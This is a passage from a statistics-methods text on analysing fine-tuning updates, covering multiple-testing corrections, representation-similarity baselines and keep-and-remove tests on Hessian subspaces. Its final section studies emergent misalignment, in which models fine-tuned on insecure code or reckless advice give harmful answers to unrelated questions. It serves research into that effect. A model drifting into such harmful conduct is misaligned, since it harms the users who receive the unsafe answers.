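When only two extra runs are possible, the first should be the closest available control, such as the same prompts with different answers. The second should repeat the studied run with a new seed and no shared examples, because without it nobody can tell whether an overlap of 0.25 is low or nearly as high as it could be. A third run can test the most likely remaining confound, for example by matching steps instead of tokens. The paper should report each overlap separately, along with each run's norm, steps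 and shared examples. Public fine-tunes of the same base model can add a rough background distribution without more training, but their recipes differ in too many ways for any one to count as a matched control.

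## Testing many layers, ranks and directions

Altaf's overlaps between control runs are averages over all of a model's attention and MLP matrices. A researcher can also search for the matrix with the largest overlap and report that the update aligns with S in, say, the output matrix of layer 14. Because this overlap is the largest of many, the value expected by chance is higher than it would be for a matrix chosen beforehand.

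The Qwen2.5-0.5B model that Altaf studied has 168 such matrices, seven in each of 24 layers. If S has nothing to do with the update, testing every matrix at the 5% level gives about 8 significant results by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is 99.98%. Testing the input and output sides, four values of k and three candidate subspaces makes 168 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 4,032 tests, and about 200 would be significant by chance. Combinations that the researcher tried but left out of the paper also count as tests.

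The largest chance value among many updates can look substantial. Suppose that each of 168 updates has a single direction, with k = 16 and d = 4,096. A random direction has 0.39% of its energy in S on average, but the largest of 168 such values would be about 0.9%.

One of Altaf's tests of edited updates shows the problem. Shrinking a whole update raised the share of 198 hard science questions that the model got right at least once in four attempts. The gain was 7.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 14.3). Altaf gives it little weight, because the paper makes about thirty such comparisons and chance alone would make one interval just exclude zero. The gain in single-attempt accuracy on school mathematics from uniform shrinking, described earlier, remains significant after any of the corrections below.

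### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level, here 0.05, by the number of tests, m. It controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. Each true null hypothesis is rejected with probability at most 0.05/m, so the probability of rejecting any of them is at most 0.05, however the tests depend on one another. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated, because they then behave like far fewer than m independent tests.

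Holm's method controls the same error rate as Bonferroni and rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1), 0.05/(m − 2) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, at most m − m₀ others can be rejected before the first true one, so the threshold for that first true one is at most 0.05/m₀. By the Bonferroni argument applied to the m₀ true hypotheses, the probability of rejecting any of them is at most 0.05.

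The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. To keep this rate at or below 5% across m tests, the researcher finds the largest j for which the jth smallest p-value is at most 0.05·j/m, and declares the j smallest p-values significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. Under arbitrary dependence, the researcher has to divide the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.7 for 168 tests.

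The table applies the three methods to five invented p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni accepts one result, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. A claim about a particular layer requires controlling the family-wise error rate, since a single false positive would make it wrong. A map of the layers where an update is enriched is still useful with a few errors, so controlling the false discovery rate is enough.

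All three methods need small p-values, and the number of null draws limits how small a p-value can be. For 168 tests, Bonferroni requires p to be below about 0.0003, which takes at least 3,359 draws per matrix. For 4,032 tests, it requires at least 80,639 draws. With 500 draws, Benjamini–Hochberg will declare either none of the 168 matrices significant or at least seven.

Sampling this many random subspaces is practical, but running this many control fine-tunes takes too much compute. With 19 control runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, even for a single matrix chosen in advance.

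### The max-statistic correction

The max-statistic correction compares the largest overlap in the model with the largest overlap that chance produces in a whole model. For layerwise overlaps it works as follows.

1. List every combination of matrix, side, k and candidate subspace that the paper might report.
2. Compute each overlap, subtract its chance value and divide by its standard deviation under the null. Without this step, narrow matrices such as the key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B would supply most of the maxima, because their chance values are higher. The chance values and standard deviations can come from formulas or from a separate batch of draws.
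3. Record the largest standardised overlap.
4. Make one null draw for the whole model, recompute all the standardised overlaps and record the largest. Repeat this B times.
5. Compute the p-value from the rank of the observed maximum among all B + 1 maxima. To get an adjusted p-value for any single matrix, compare its own standardised overlap with the same B null maxima.

With 999 draws, the p-value can be as low as 0.001, whether the list contains 168 tests or 4,032. For the overall p-value to be valid, the observed result only has to be equivalent to one more random draw when the null hypothesis is true. For the adjusted p-values for single matrices to be valid, a real alignment in one matrix must also leave the distribution of chance results in the others unchanged.

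This is a version of Westfall and Young's method, which gains power by using the dependence among the tests. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that the method is the best possible single-step method for controlling the family-wise error rate when there are very many tests, dependence stays within blocks of tests, and few effects are real.

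Step 4 has to draw all layers together because overlaps in different layers of a model tend to rise and fall together. If 168 standardised overlaps are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the 5% threshold for the largest overlap is about 3.2 standard deviations. Drawing each matrix separately would remove the correlation and raise the threshold to 3.4, so the test would miss some real effects.

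For an average over layers, separate draws cause false positives instead. The average of 168 standardised overlaps has a standard deviation of 0.08 if the overlaps are independent, but 0.71 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, an average of 0.2 would look highly significant against separate draws (p = 0.005), although chance exceeds it about 39% of the time. Separate draws also cause false positives when the summary is the number of significant layers. Joint draws give the correct null distribution for any such summary, provided the researcher computes it the same way for the real data and every draw.

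### Convergence between vision and language models

A search over layers inflated the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if one processes images and another text. The usual test gives 1,024 images to a vision model and the matching texts to a language model. It then compares every layer of one model with every layer of the other and uses the highest similarity score as the result.

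Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that these scores rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width. Let the rows of X and Y be two models' centred activations for the same n inputs. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖).

If X and Y are unrelated, the entries of XᵀY average zero, but their squares have a positive average, and wider models have more entries. For isotropic Gaussian activations of width d, the chance value is about d/(n + d), so two unrelated models with 1,024 dimensions would score about 0.5 on 1,024 inputs. If the variance is uneven, the participation ratio replaces d.

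Measures based on neighbours are much less affected. Mutual k-nearest neighbours, for example, is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. With n inputs, its chance value is k/(n − 1) whatever the width, or about 1% for k = 10 and n = 1,000.

The other cause is depth, because deeper models offer more pairs of layers to search. Let M be the number of pairs, and suppose that each score exceeds its mean μ by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2σ²). The probability that at least one score exceeds its mean by that much is then at most M times this bound. Gröger and colleagues use this to show that the expected maximum is at most μ + 3σ√(log M). The bound holds even if the layers are dependent, and it grows slowly with M. Going from two 12-layer models to two 32-layer models multiplies the number of pairs by about seven but raises √(log M) by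 only 18%.

The correction shuffles the texts so that they no longer match the images, applies the same shuffle to every layer, and takes the maximum score over all pairs of layers. It repeats this several hundred times and uses the 95th percentile of these maxima, τ, as the new zero. An observed maximum T then becomes (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ. In simulations with unrelated models, scores still rose with model depth when each pair of layers was corrected separately before taking the maximum. Correcting the maximum itself removed the rise.

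They then repeated the test on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table gives the correlation between the language model's capability and the similarity score across all 204 pairs, except for Procrustes similarity, which they computed on a set of 48.

| Similarity measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
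| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global measures, which compare all activations at once, lost much of their trend, while the neighbour measures kept theirs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and the corrected values depend on which models are sampled. The RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA on centred data, fell from 0.92 to 0.31 on the smaller set of 48 pairs.

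All 204 pairs were significant for both kinds of measure, mostly with p-values of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. The p-values alone would therefore not have shown the difference between the measures. Only the size of the corrected scores showed that the trend had weakened.

In a September 2026 follow-up, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues kept the correction but disputed the conclusion. They point out that the neighbour measures differ from CKA in being local and in ignoring exact distances. To separate these two differences, they built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model they computed the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 inputs, and counted the links that two models share.

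The corrected overlap of these trees also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with the neighbour measure was 0.968 across the 204 pairs. When the researchers also required the distances along the shared links to agree, the local and global scores fell at similar rates and the trend flattened. They conclude that models converge on relations between inputs at both scales, but much less on distances.

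The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so it is less global than its name suggests. These links make up at least half of the tree, which could explain much of the 0.968.

### Rotations instead of permutations

Gröger and colleagues could shuffle their data because it consists of matched pairs. An update and a reference subspace contain no such pairs, so a researcher has to randomise their orientation instead. How to do the equivalent of using one shuffle for all layers depends on the null.

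- If S is a single subspace of the residual stream, each draw is one random subspace, which the researcher uses in every layer. Updates in different layers can share directions, such as the mean activation, and a random subspace that leans towards one of these will score high in many layers at once.
- If every layer has its own S, each draw is one random rotation of the residual stream, which turns all the subspaces together and preserves the angles between them. The spaces inside attention heads and MLPs have their own coordinates and need their own rotations.
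- For a covariance-shaped null, each draw is a random set of tokens, and the researcher uses the centred activations of those same tokens in every layer.
- For a specificity claim, each draw is a control fine-tune. However many matrices it has, one run supplies one maximum. With so few draws, the means and standard deviations for step 2 should come from all the runs, including the studied one, so that the calculation treats them alike.

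The same bound on the maximum applies here, because it doesn't depend on where the scores come from. For independent, normally distributed overlaps, the largest of 168 is on average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 4,032 is about 3.6 above. A wider model raises the chance value of CKA but lowers the chance value of subspace overlap, k/d, if k stays the same.

### Dead salmon and random networks

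In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the scan that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with an untrained language model. It passes 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights, and correlates each principal component in each layer with the sentiment of the sentence. Some of the correlations are significant at the 5% level.

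The paper deliberately reports these results uncorrected and predicts that they would not survive Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It calls this the easy case. In the harder cases, the effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network, so no correction for the number of tests removes it. For example, the sentiment classifiers described earlier beat guessing but not classifiers trained on randomised copies of BERT.

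Classifiers for parts of speech did better, and in the middle layers they significantly beat the randomised copies. Much of this information is already in the word embeddings and remains after passing through random layers, so guessing was too weak a baseline for all the layers. With 100 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers would require 0.0042. A max-statistic correction could use the same 100 copies, because each copy gives a result for every layer.

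*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) compares how different image encoders arrange words. As a baseline, it shuffles the words 1,000 times, exchanging only words of equal length. Every real score, including those for an untrained encoder, exceeded all 1,000 shuffled scores. Scoring significantly higher than the shuffles therefore cannot be evidence of learning, and the paper also compares the trained encoders with the untrained one.

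A Bonferroni correction over 168 matrices raises the threshold from 1.6 to 3.4 standard deviations. This makes no difference to an overlap thousands of standard deviations above the isotropic chance value, like the one estimated earlier for Qwen3-8B. Using a covariance-shaped null or a control fine-tune can still change the conclusion. The correction matters most when the spread under the null is wide, as it is for single directions, small control groups and tests of behaviour.

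### Layers are not replications

A p-value or an interval accounts only for the kind of variation included in its calculation, so the researcher has to decide what counts as one independent observation (the unit of inference).

Altaf uses a layer bootstrap because matrices in the same layer receive related inputs and errors, so the 168 matrices are not 168 independent observations. The bootstrap draws 24 layers at random with replacement, keeps all the matrices of each drawn layer together and recomputes the average. The middle 95% of many such averages forms the interval. If the seven matrices in each layer were perfectly correlated, resampling them individually would make the interval √7, or about 2.6, times too narrow. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so the layer bootstrap's interval may still be somewhat too narrow.

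The layer bootstrap uses only one training run, so it doesn't measure variation between runs. In Altaf's preference experiment, the update trained on partly swapped labels had a higher stable rank than the real one by 0.002 of the maximum, with a layer interval of 0.000 to 0.004. Repeating the real run with a new seed and new data changed the stable rank by 0.001. The swapped labels may therefore have had no effect beyond ordinary variation between runs. For SmolLM2, the stable ranks of the instruction and code updates differed by 0.009, much more than the change of at most 0.0003 from a second seed.

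Random subspaces have the same limitation, because the update stays fixed while S varies. A million draws can show that this particular update is enriched in S, but not that an update from another seed would be. Claims about the effect of a kind of training need several runs. If each of five seeds has its own control run and the studied run has the higher overlap in all five pairs, a one-sided sign test gives p = 1/32, or about 0.03. With only four pairs, the same result gives p = 1/16, or about 0.06.

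For tests of behaviour, Nadaf counts clusters of prompts instead of answers, because answers to the same question are correlated. The main comparisons use 50 answers to each of eight standard questions. If the correlation were 0.3, these 400 answers would give about as much information as 25 independent ones.

Models can also be clustered, for example by family. Holmström and colleagues correlated several measures of multilingual representations with how well 21 models transfer between languages. One measure had a correlation of 0.84, with p below 0.001 when the models were treated as independent. When they shuffled the transfer scores only within each model family, p rose to 0.405. The correlation could therefore come mostly from differences between families, though a test within small families also has little power. Another measure, with a correlation of 0.90, remained significant under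 the same test (p = 0.014).

### Fixing the choices in advance

The simplest way to avoid a correction is to run fewer tests. Before computing any overlap, a researcher can write down the matrices, the side, the value of k and the size of overlap that would count as support. Nadaf set such thresholds in advance for two comparisons between subspaces.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results can be arbitrary as well as biased. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) trains classifiers to read a quantity from each layer of a network and then removes the direction they use. In some networks, several layers tie for the highest accuracy, so the measured effect of the removal depends on which of them the software happens to return.

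The choice of k needs the same care. In one of Jiang's tasks, tracking how deeply brackets are nested, removing random subspaces also did noticeable damage above k = 32. Jiang therefore compares networks at a shared k rather than a separate k for each. Researchers with no reason to prefer one k can plot the overlap and its chance value for the whole range and include every k in the max-statistic correction.

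Researchers can still explore many options if they confirm the result on new data. They train the studied model twice, with different seeds and no shared examples, and use the first run to choose the matrix, the side and k. Testing only that choice on the second run needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The second run also gives a fairer estimate of the overlap's size. If all 168 matrices had the same true overlap and independent errors, the largest estimate in the first run would be too high by about 2.7 standard deviations on average, but the second run's estimate for that matrix would not have this bias.

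S must be independent of both runs. If S comes from a set of prompts, the confirmation should also re-estimate it from new prompts, because a chance feature of the first set could otherwise produce the same overlap twice.

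## Whether the aligned part of an update does the work

The part of an update that lies in a subspace can contribute almost nothing to learning, even when the overlap is thousands of times its chance value, appears in every network tested, and survives any correction for multiple testing. In the best-documented case, researchers found that nearly all of the gradient lay in a tiny subspace defined by the Hessian, but a later intervention showed that training progressed through the part of the update outside it.

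The Hessian is a table with one row and one column for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope of the loss along the row's weight changes as the column's weight changes. A small move along one eigenvector of the Hessian leaves the slope along the others nearly unchanged, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The loss rises steeply on both sides along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue and is nearly flat along one whose eigenvalue is close to zero.

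In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer reported captured energy close to 1 for image classifiers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). Both datasets have ten classes, so S was the span of the top ten eigenvectors. One of their networks had about 90,000 weights, so a random ten-dimensional subspace would capture about 0.01% of the energy. S changed little over hundreds of steps, while the span of the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

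To first order, a step −ηg, where g is the gradient and η the learning rate, lowers the loss by η‖g‖². If nearly all of ‖g‖² lies in S, a step projected onto S should lower the loss almost as much. They concluded from this that learning "may happen in a tiny, slowly-evolving subspace".

One of their controls, training on random labels, gives a reason for caution. They used the cosine between g and the Hessian times g as a substitute for the captured energy because it takes less compute. For the MNIST networks, it was 0.96 or 0.97 with real labels and still 0.86 with random labels, so the alignment does not depend on any real relation between images and labels. But a network can memorise random labels, so this control could not fully separate alignment from learning.

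### Keeping the aligned part, then removing it

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the argument directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained three small networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimating each gradient from a random minibatch of 50 examples.

| Network | Training data | Dimension of S | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer fully connected network, width 200 | 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 |
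| Three-layer convolutional network, width 32 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 0.001 |
| Two-layer transformer, width 64 | 1,000 film-review sentences (SST2) | 2 | 0.001 |

They tracked a moving average of the gradient's alignment with S. Once it passed 0.95, one copy of the run kept only the part of each step inside S ("Dom-SGD"), and another kept only the part outside S ("Bulk-SGD"). They recomputed S at every step. Their alignment measure is a ratio of lengths, so 0.95 corresponds to a captured energy of about 0.90.

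When each update kept only its part inside S, the loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Keeping only the part outside S removed most of every step, yet the loss fell as fast as in ordinary SGD. The networks still had more to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer. Training with only the part inside S also failed with a different loss function and with two standard image architectures, VGG11 and ResNet8.

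To find the cause of the alignment, Song and colleagues switched the MNIST network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from all the training data. The alignment fell almost to zero. It jumped almost to 1 when they switched a full-batch run to SGD. The loss changed smoothly through both switches, and the two methods followed nearly the same path through weight space, so minibatch noise had changed the gradient's direction without much changing where training went.

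### A steep valley with two weights

Song and colleagues reproduce the effect with two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½(1000x² + y²).

The curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so S is the x-axis. The gradient is (1000x, y). At x = 0.01 and y = 1 it is (10, 1), and 99% of its squared length lies along x. But the loss at this point is ½(0.1 + 1) = 0.55, and x accounts for only 0.05 of it, or 9%. Steps along x alone can lower the loss only to 0.50, while steps along y alone can lower it to 0.05.

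A displacement c along a direction with curvature λ adds ½λc² to the loss and λ²c² to the gradient's energy. The gradient energy per unit of loss is therefore 2λ, which is 1,000 times as large along x as along y.

At a learning rate of 0.0001, full-batch gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999 at each step. Starting from (1, 1), the x and y components of the gradient are equal after about 66 steps. After 100 steps, the x component holds less than 0.1% of the gradient's energy, so the gradient is no longer aligned with the x direction.

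In the toy version of SGD, noise keeps x from settling on the valley floor. Each step uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random, and the two average to L. The extra term pushes x by 0.01y in one direction or the other. These pushes balance the pull towards the valley floor when x is typically about 0.023y from it. At that distance, the gradient is about 23 times as large along x as along y, so x accounts for about 99.8% of the energy throughout training.

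The movements along x keep cancelling, though, while those along y add up. Over 20,000 steps, y falls from 1 to about 0.14. If x starts and ends at its typical distance from the floor, x accounts for less than 0.1% of the total update's energy. A subspace can therefore contain almost all of the gradient at a typical step but almost none of the resulting update ΔW.

According to *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026), a consistent signal accumulates in proportion to the number of steps, while zero-mean minibatch noise accumulates only in proportion to the square root of that number. A signal one hundredth the size of the noise therefore matches it after 10,000 steps. In a steep direction the noise accumulates even less, because the curvature keeps pulling the weights back. The real networks behaved the same way in Song and colleagues' experiments. The weights stayed close to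 where they had been at the switch in the keep-only runs, but moved away about as fast as under ordinary SGD in the remove-only runs.

### The noise-only gradient as a baseline

The isotropic chance value of 0.01% was the wrong baseline for a claim about learning. A better one is the alignment that noise would produce if there were nothing left to learn. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) derives this alignment for quadratic losses.

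Suppose the weights sit at the bottom of a valley and random noise disturbs every step. Let κᵢ² be the variance of the noise along eigenvector i. For small learning rates, the displacement in that direction settles at a variance of about ηκᵢ²/(2λᵢ). The gradient is λᵢ times the displacement, so its energy there is about ηλᵢκᵢ²/2. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the expected captured energy is about

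(λ₁ + … + λ_k) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

the share of the total curvature that belongs to S. For the toy loss this is 1000/1001, or 99.9%. (The formula assumes many dimensions. With only two, the ratio averages about 97%.) A gradient with no information about the data would pass the 2018 test.

Real minibatch noise is stronger in steep directions, which raises the baseline further. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) derives, for the model it studies, a noise standard deviation proportional to √λ, where λ is the curvature. The energy of a noise-only gradient then grows as λ² instead of λ. For example, if ten directions have a curvature of 50 and 100,000 others have 0.005, the top ten capture 50% of the energy of a noise-only gradient under isotropic noise, but 99.99% under the √λ noise.

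Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, measured the directions of this noise in three small image classifiers. The top nine directions in which gradients vary between examples overlapped almost perfectly with the top nine eigenvectors of the Hessian. They did not need the noise-only captured energy. It should be far above k/d, though it also depends on how much of the variance falls outside those nine directions.

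How to measure this baseline depends on which gradient the claim concerns. For minibatch gradients, a researcher can subtract the full-batch gradient at the same weights and compute the captured energy of the remainder. The 2018 and 2025 papers instead plot the full-batch gradient at weights that SGD has reached, where the noise acts by displacing the weights. The matching control is to run full-batch descent until the loss levels off, then add noise to each step and measure the alignment that appears. When Song and colleagues ran a similar test, adding isotropic noise to full-batch steps during training, more noise produced more alignment.

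This baseline is a covariance-shaped null that uses the covariance of the training noise. If a gradient is no more aligned with S than this baseline, it may still contain a useful signal in S, but its alignment is not evidence of one.

### Why the first-order argument fails

The argument that a projected step should lower the loss leaves out curvature. Along x, the expected change in the toy loss from one step is

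−ηg_x² + ½ · 1000 · η² · (g_x² + noise variance).

At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient along x is 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 100. With η = 0.0001, the first term is −0.01 and the second is about +0.05, so a step along x raises the loss by about 0.04 on average. A step along y lowers it by only 0.0001, but training takes thousands of these steps.

Deng and colleagues turn this calculation into a condition on the learning rate. At this point in the toy model, steps along x lower the expected loss only if η is below about 0.00002, while steps along y lower it for any η below 1. When η is between these limits, the keep-only step raises the loss and the remove-only step lowers it, as in the experiments. Deng and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever the alignment is below a critical value, which approaches 1 as the gap in curvature grows.

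With a smaller learning rate, the keep-only step would make some progress, but only until it removed the small part of the loss that x contributes. The order of the two limits can also reverse when the loss has almost converged. The proofs cover only quadratic losses, so they explain how the effect can arise but don't establish that the same conditions apply to every network.

### What the removed part still does

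The keep-and-remove result has been repeated in a setting closer to an update between checkpoints. In Local SGD, several machines train separately for a while and then average their weights. When *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) kept only the part of each round's averaged change that lies inside S, the loss stalled or diverged. Removing that part gave results that closely matched standard training.

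The alignment can also arise without minibatch noise. When Song and colleagues trained the MNIST network by full-batch descent at a learning rate of 0.1, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η, or 20. Above that value, each step overshoots the valley floor by more than the last, so the weights oscillate across it. The gradient again aligned with S. The keep-only run still failed, and the remove-only run still worked.

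Optimizers other than plain SGD weaken the alignment. On the MNIST network, S captured about 25% to 64% of each step's energy with momentum and at most 25% with Adam. Keep-only training failed with both. A researcher studying an Adam-trained language model therefore cannot assume that its steps lie mostly in the top Hessian directions, let alone its updates.

The part inside S does affect training in other ways. Song and colleagues found that removing it made the largest curvature rise faster than under SGD. *BSFA* (2025) scales the two parts of the step separately and finds that the part inside S mainly affects stability, while the part outside mainly affects speed. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removes the part inside S from the start of training. Training then frequently diverged at larger learning rates, but when it didn't diverge, accuracy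 often matched or beat that of SGD. *DOME* (2025) calls S a "nuisance subspace" that an optimizer can weaken without harming learning. That description fits the loss at small learning rates better than stability.

### Other tiny subspaces

None of this rules out training in some other small subspace. Earlier researchers trained a ResNet8 on CIFAR-10 within 15 dimensions found by PCA on a previous training path. Song and colleagues see no conflict, because PCA finds the directions the weights move in, which in the toy model would be y rather than the top Hessian direction.

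*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" for a different subspace than the other paper does, so the two papers' results don't contradict each other, although they sound opposed. It examines how small changes to the initial weights affect the final weights, and its bulk consists of the directions in which those changes pass through training almost unchanged. Training confined to the bulk failed unless the subspace had about 4,000 dimensions, while about 750 to 1,000 dimensions outside the bulk were enough.

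AliAhmad and Shukla (2026) give the most direct defence of the tiny-subspace picture in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*. They trained small networks to solve differential equations. At each step they chose the fewest eigenvectors that together held a set share of the gradient's energy, rather than the eigenvectors with the most curvature. For a wave equation and a network of 1,981 weights, they ran gradient descent with a line search, which adjusts the length of each step. The final error was 0.158 without restriction, 0.170 with 99% of the energy kept and 0.192 with 95%. With a fixed step length, the selection narrowed to the single steepest direction and progress nearly stopped.

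AliAhmad and Shukla's result supports the claim that high curvature was the wrong criterion for choosing directions. It is weaker evidence that training happens in a small space, because their subspace changes at every step and depends on the gradient it is meant to contain. For example, the line along the current gradient is a one-dimensional subspace that contains the whole step, and training confined to it is ordinary gradient descent. Over 10,000 steps, such lines can together span thousands of dimensions. They also ran each configuration only once, and they acknowledge that an energy threshold cannot separate useful parts of the gradient from noise.

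### The keep-and-remove test

The same two interventions can test any claim that the part of an update in S produces some effect, such as lower loss or harmful answers. One applies only the part in S, and the other applies only the rest of the update.

| Keep only the part in S | Remove only the part in S | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Effect remains | Effect disappears | The part in S produces the effect |
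| Effect disappears | Effect remains | The part in S is irrelevant to this effect |
| Effect remains | Effect remains | Either part is enough alone |
| Effect disappears | Effect disappears | The effect needs both parts, or the projection does general damage |

Each outcome needs a comparison with a random subspace, because removing any large part of an update will usually weaken its effect. Ideally, the random subspace has the same dimension as S and holds the same share of the update's energy, but an ordinary random draw cannot match both. If S has 16 of 4,096 dimensions and holds 3% of the energy, a random 16-dimensional subspace holds only about 0.4%, and a random subspace needs about 123 dimensions to hold 3%.

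For a single step g, tilting the random subspace towards g solves this. Let e be the share of energy to match.

1. Draw a random unit vector r perpendicular to g.
2. Form w = √e · g/‖g‖ + √(1 − e) · r.
3. Add k − 1 random directions perpendicular to both g and r.

This subspace has dimension k and captures exactly a fraction e of the energy (squared norm) of g. Removing it leaves (1 − e)g plus a random vector of length √(e(1 − e))‖g‖. For a weight matrix, a researcher can mix a random basis with the update's strongest output directions until the captured fraction equals e.

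The construction also gives the expected result of the Hessian experiment if only the amount of energy mattered. At e = 0.9, the keep-only step contains 0.9g and should make about 90% of the usual progress, while the remove-only step contains 0.1g and should make about 10%. Song and colleagues did not run this control, but they observed almost no progress with the keep-only step and normal progress with the remove-only step, so running it probably would not change their conclusion.

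Changes of equal energy can disturb a model by different amounts, so the GCPO intervention could not rule out greater sensitivity in the top directions as an explanation. The test also doesn't show whether an effect is specific to one behavior. In the safety-subspace study, the top alignment directions had more effect than random ones of equal energy, but they affected mathematics as well as harm.

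### How the test can mislead

When the projection applies throughout training, the main danger is that the optimizer may compensate by learning the same behaviour through directions outside S. If the remove-only run performs as well as the ordinary run, then training can succeed without S, but the ordinary run may still have used it. In the Hessian case, the keep-only run helps to resolve this, because it shows that the part of the update inside S could not lower the loss alone. Another check is to measure the change in loss after one projected step, before the network can adapt.

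Removing the part in S from a finished update gives the model no chance to relearn the behaviour. If this removes the behaviour, but training with S blocked still produces it, the original run relied on S even though training could have produced the behaviour without it.

A network can also compensate for a removal made after training. Suppose that a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 40% of questions and that either of two layers is enough to cause them. Removing the part of the update in S from one layer might leave the rate at 38%, while removing it from both lowers it to 2%, so testing one layer at a time would miss the effect. Normalisation can also hide the effect of a removal, because it rescales the weakened signal before the next layer receives it.

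The opposite error occurs when removing part of the update breaks the network. The remaining weights developed alongside the removed part and may produce nonsense without it, which would also lower the rate of harmful answers. The researcher therefore needs to measure unrelated abilities as well, and to compare the removal with shrinking the whole update to the same norm.

With Adam, a step can lie partly inside S even when the gradient has been projected out of it, because Adam rescales each entry separately. Momentum can also reintroduce gradients from before the projection began. Song and colleagues avoided both problems by projecting the final step, after the optimizer's rescaling.

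## One claim measured against several baselines: the persona subspace

In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or reckless financial advice, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, found that it largely disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

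Nadaf proposes that the model already represents what kind of author it is imitating, and that bad advice on one subject shifts this representation for every subject. The evidence comes from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and includes overlaps, gradients and interventions, most of which are compared with more than one baseline.

The persona subspace comes from the released model, before any fine-tuning, so a later overlap with a fine-tune cannot be circular. The model first writes a text under a neutral prompt, then reads that text after a "reckless" prompt and after a "cautious" one. The difference between the two sets of activations, averaged over the text, gives one vector per layer. Twelve prompt pairs and 24 layers give 288 vectors for each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), and the top four directions of these vectors form that domain's persona subspace.

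### Sharing across domains

If the model has a general representation of a reckless author, the four persona subspaces should be similar. Their average overlap is 0.513, compared with an expected 4/5,120, or 0.00078, for random four-dimensional subspaces of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream. Nadaf repeated the extraction with prompts that contrast writing styles, such as formal and casual, and with prompts that contrast topics.

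| Contrast | Average overlap between domains | Relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 times |
| Writing style | 0.801 | 1,026 times |
| Topic | 0.455 | 583 times |

All three contrasts are hundreds of times above the isotropic chance value, so the figure of 657 is weak evidence of anything specific to personas. Uneven variance in the activations could produce some of the overlap. The wording of the prompts could too, since the persona prompts share a sentence and differ only in the description of the author.

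Self-overlap measures how little a contrast changes from one domain to another. It is higher for the style contrast than for the persona contrast, because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine and in code, whereas reckless medical advice has less in common with reckless code. This doesn't show that the persona subspace is only a matter of style, since two contrasts could each have a self-overlap of 1 and still lie in perpendicular subspaces.

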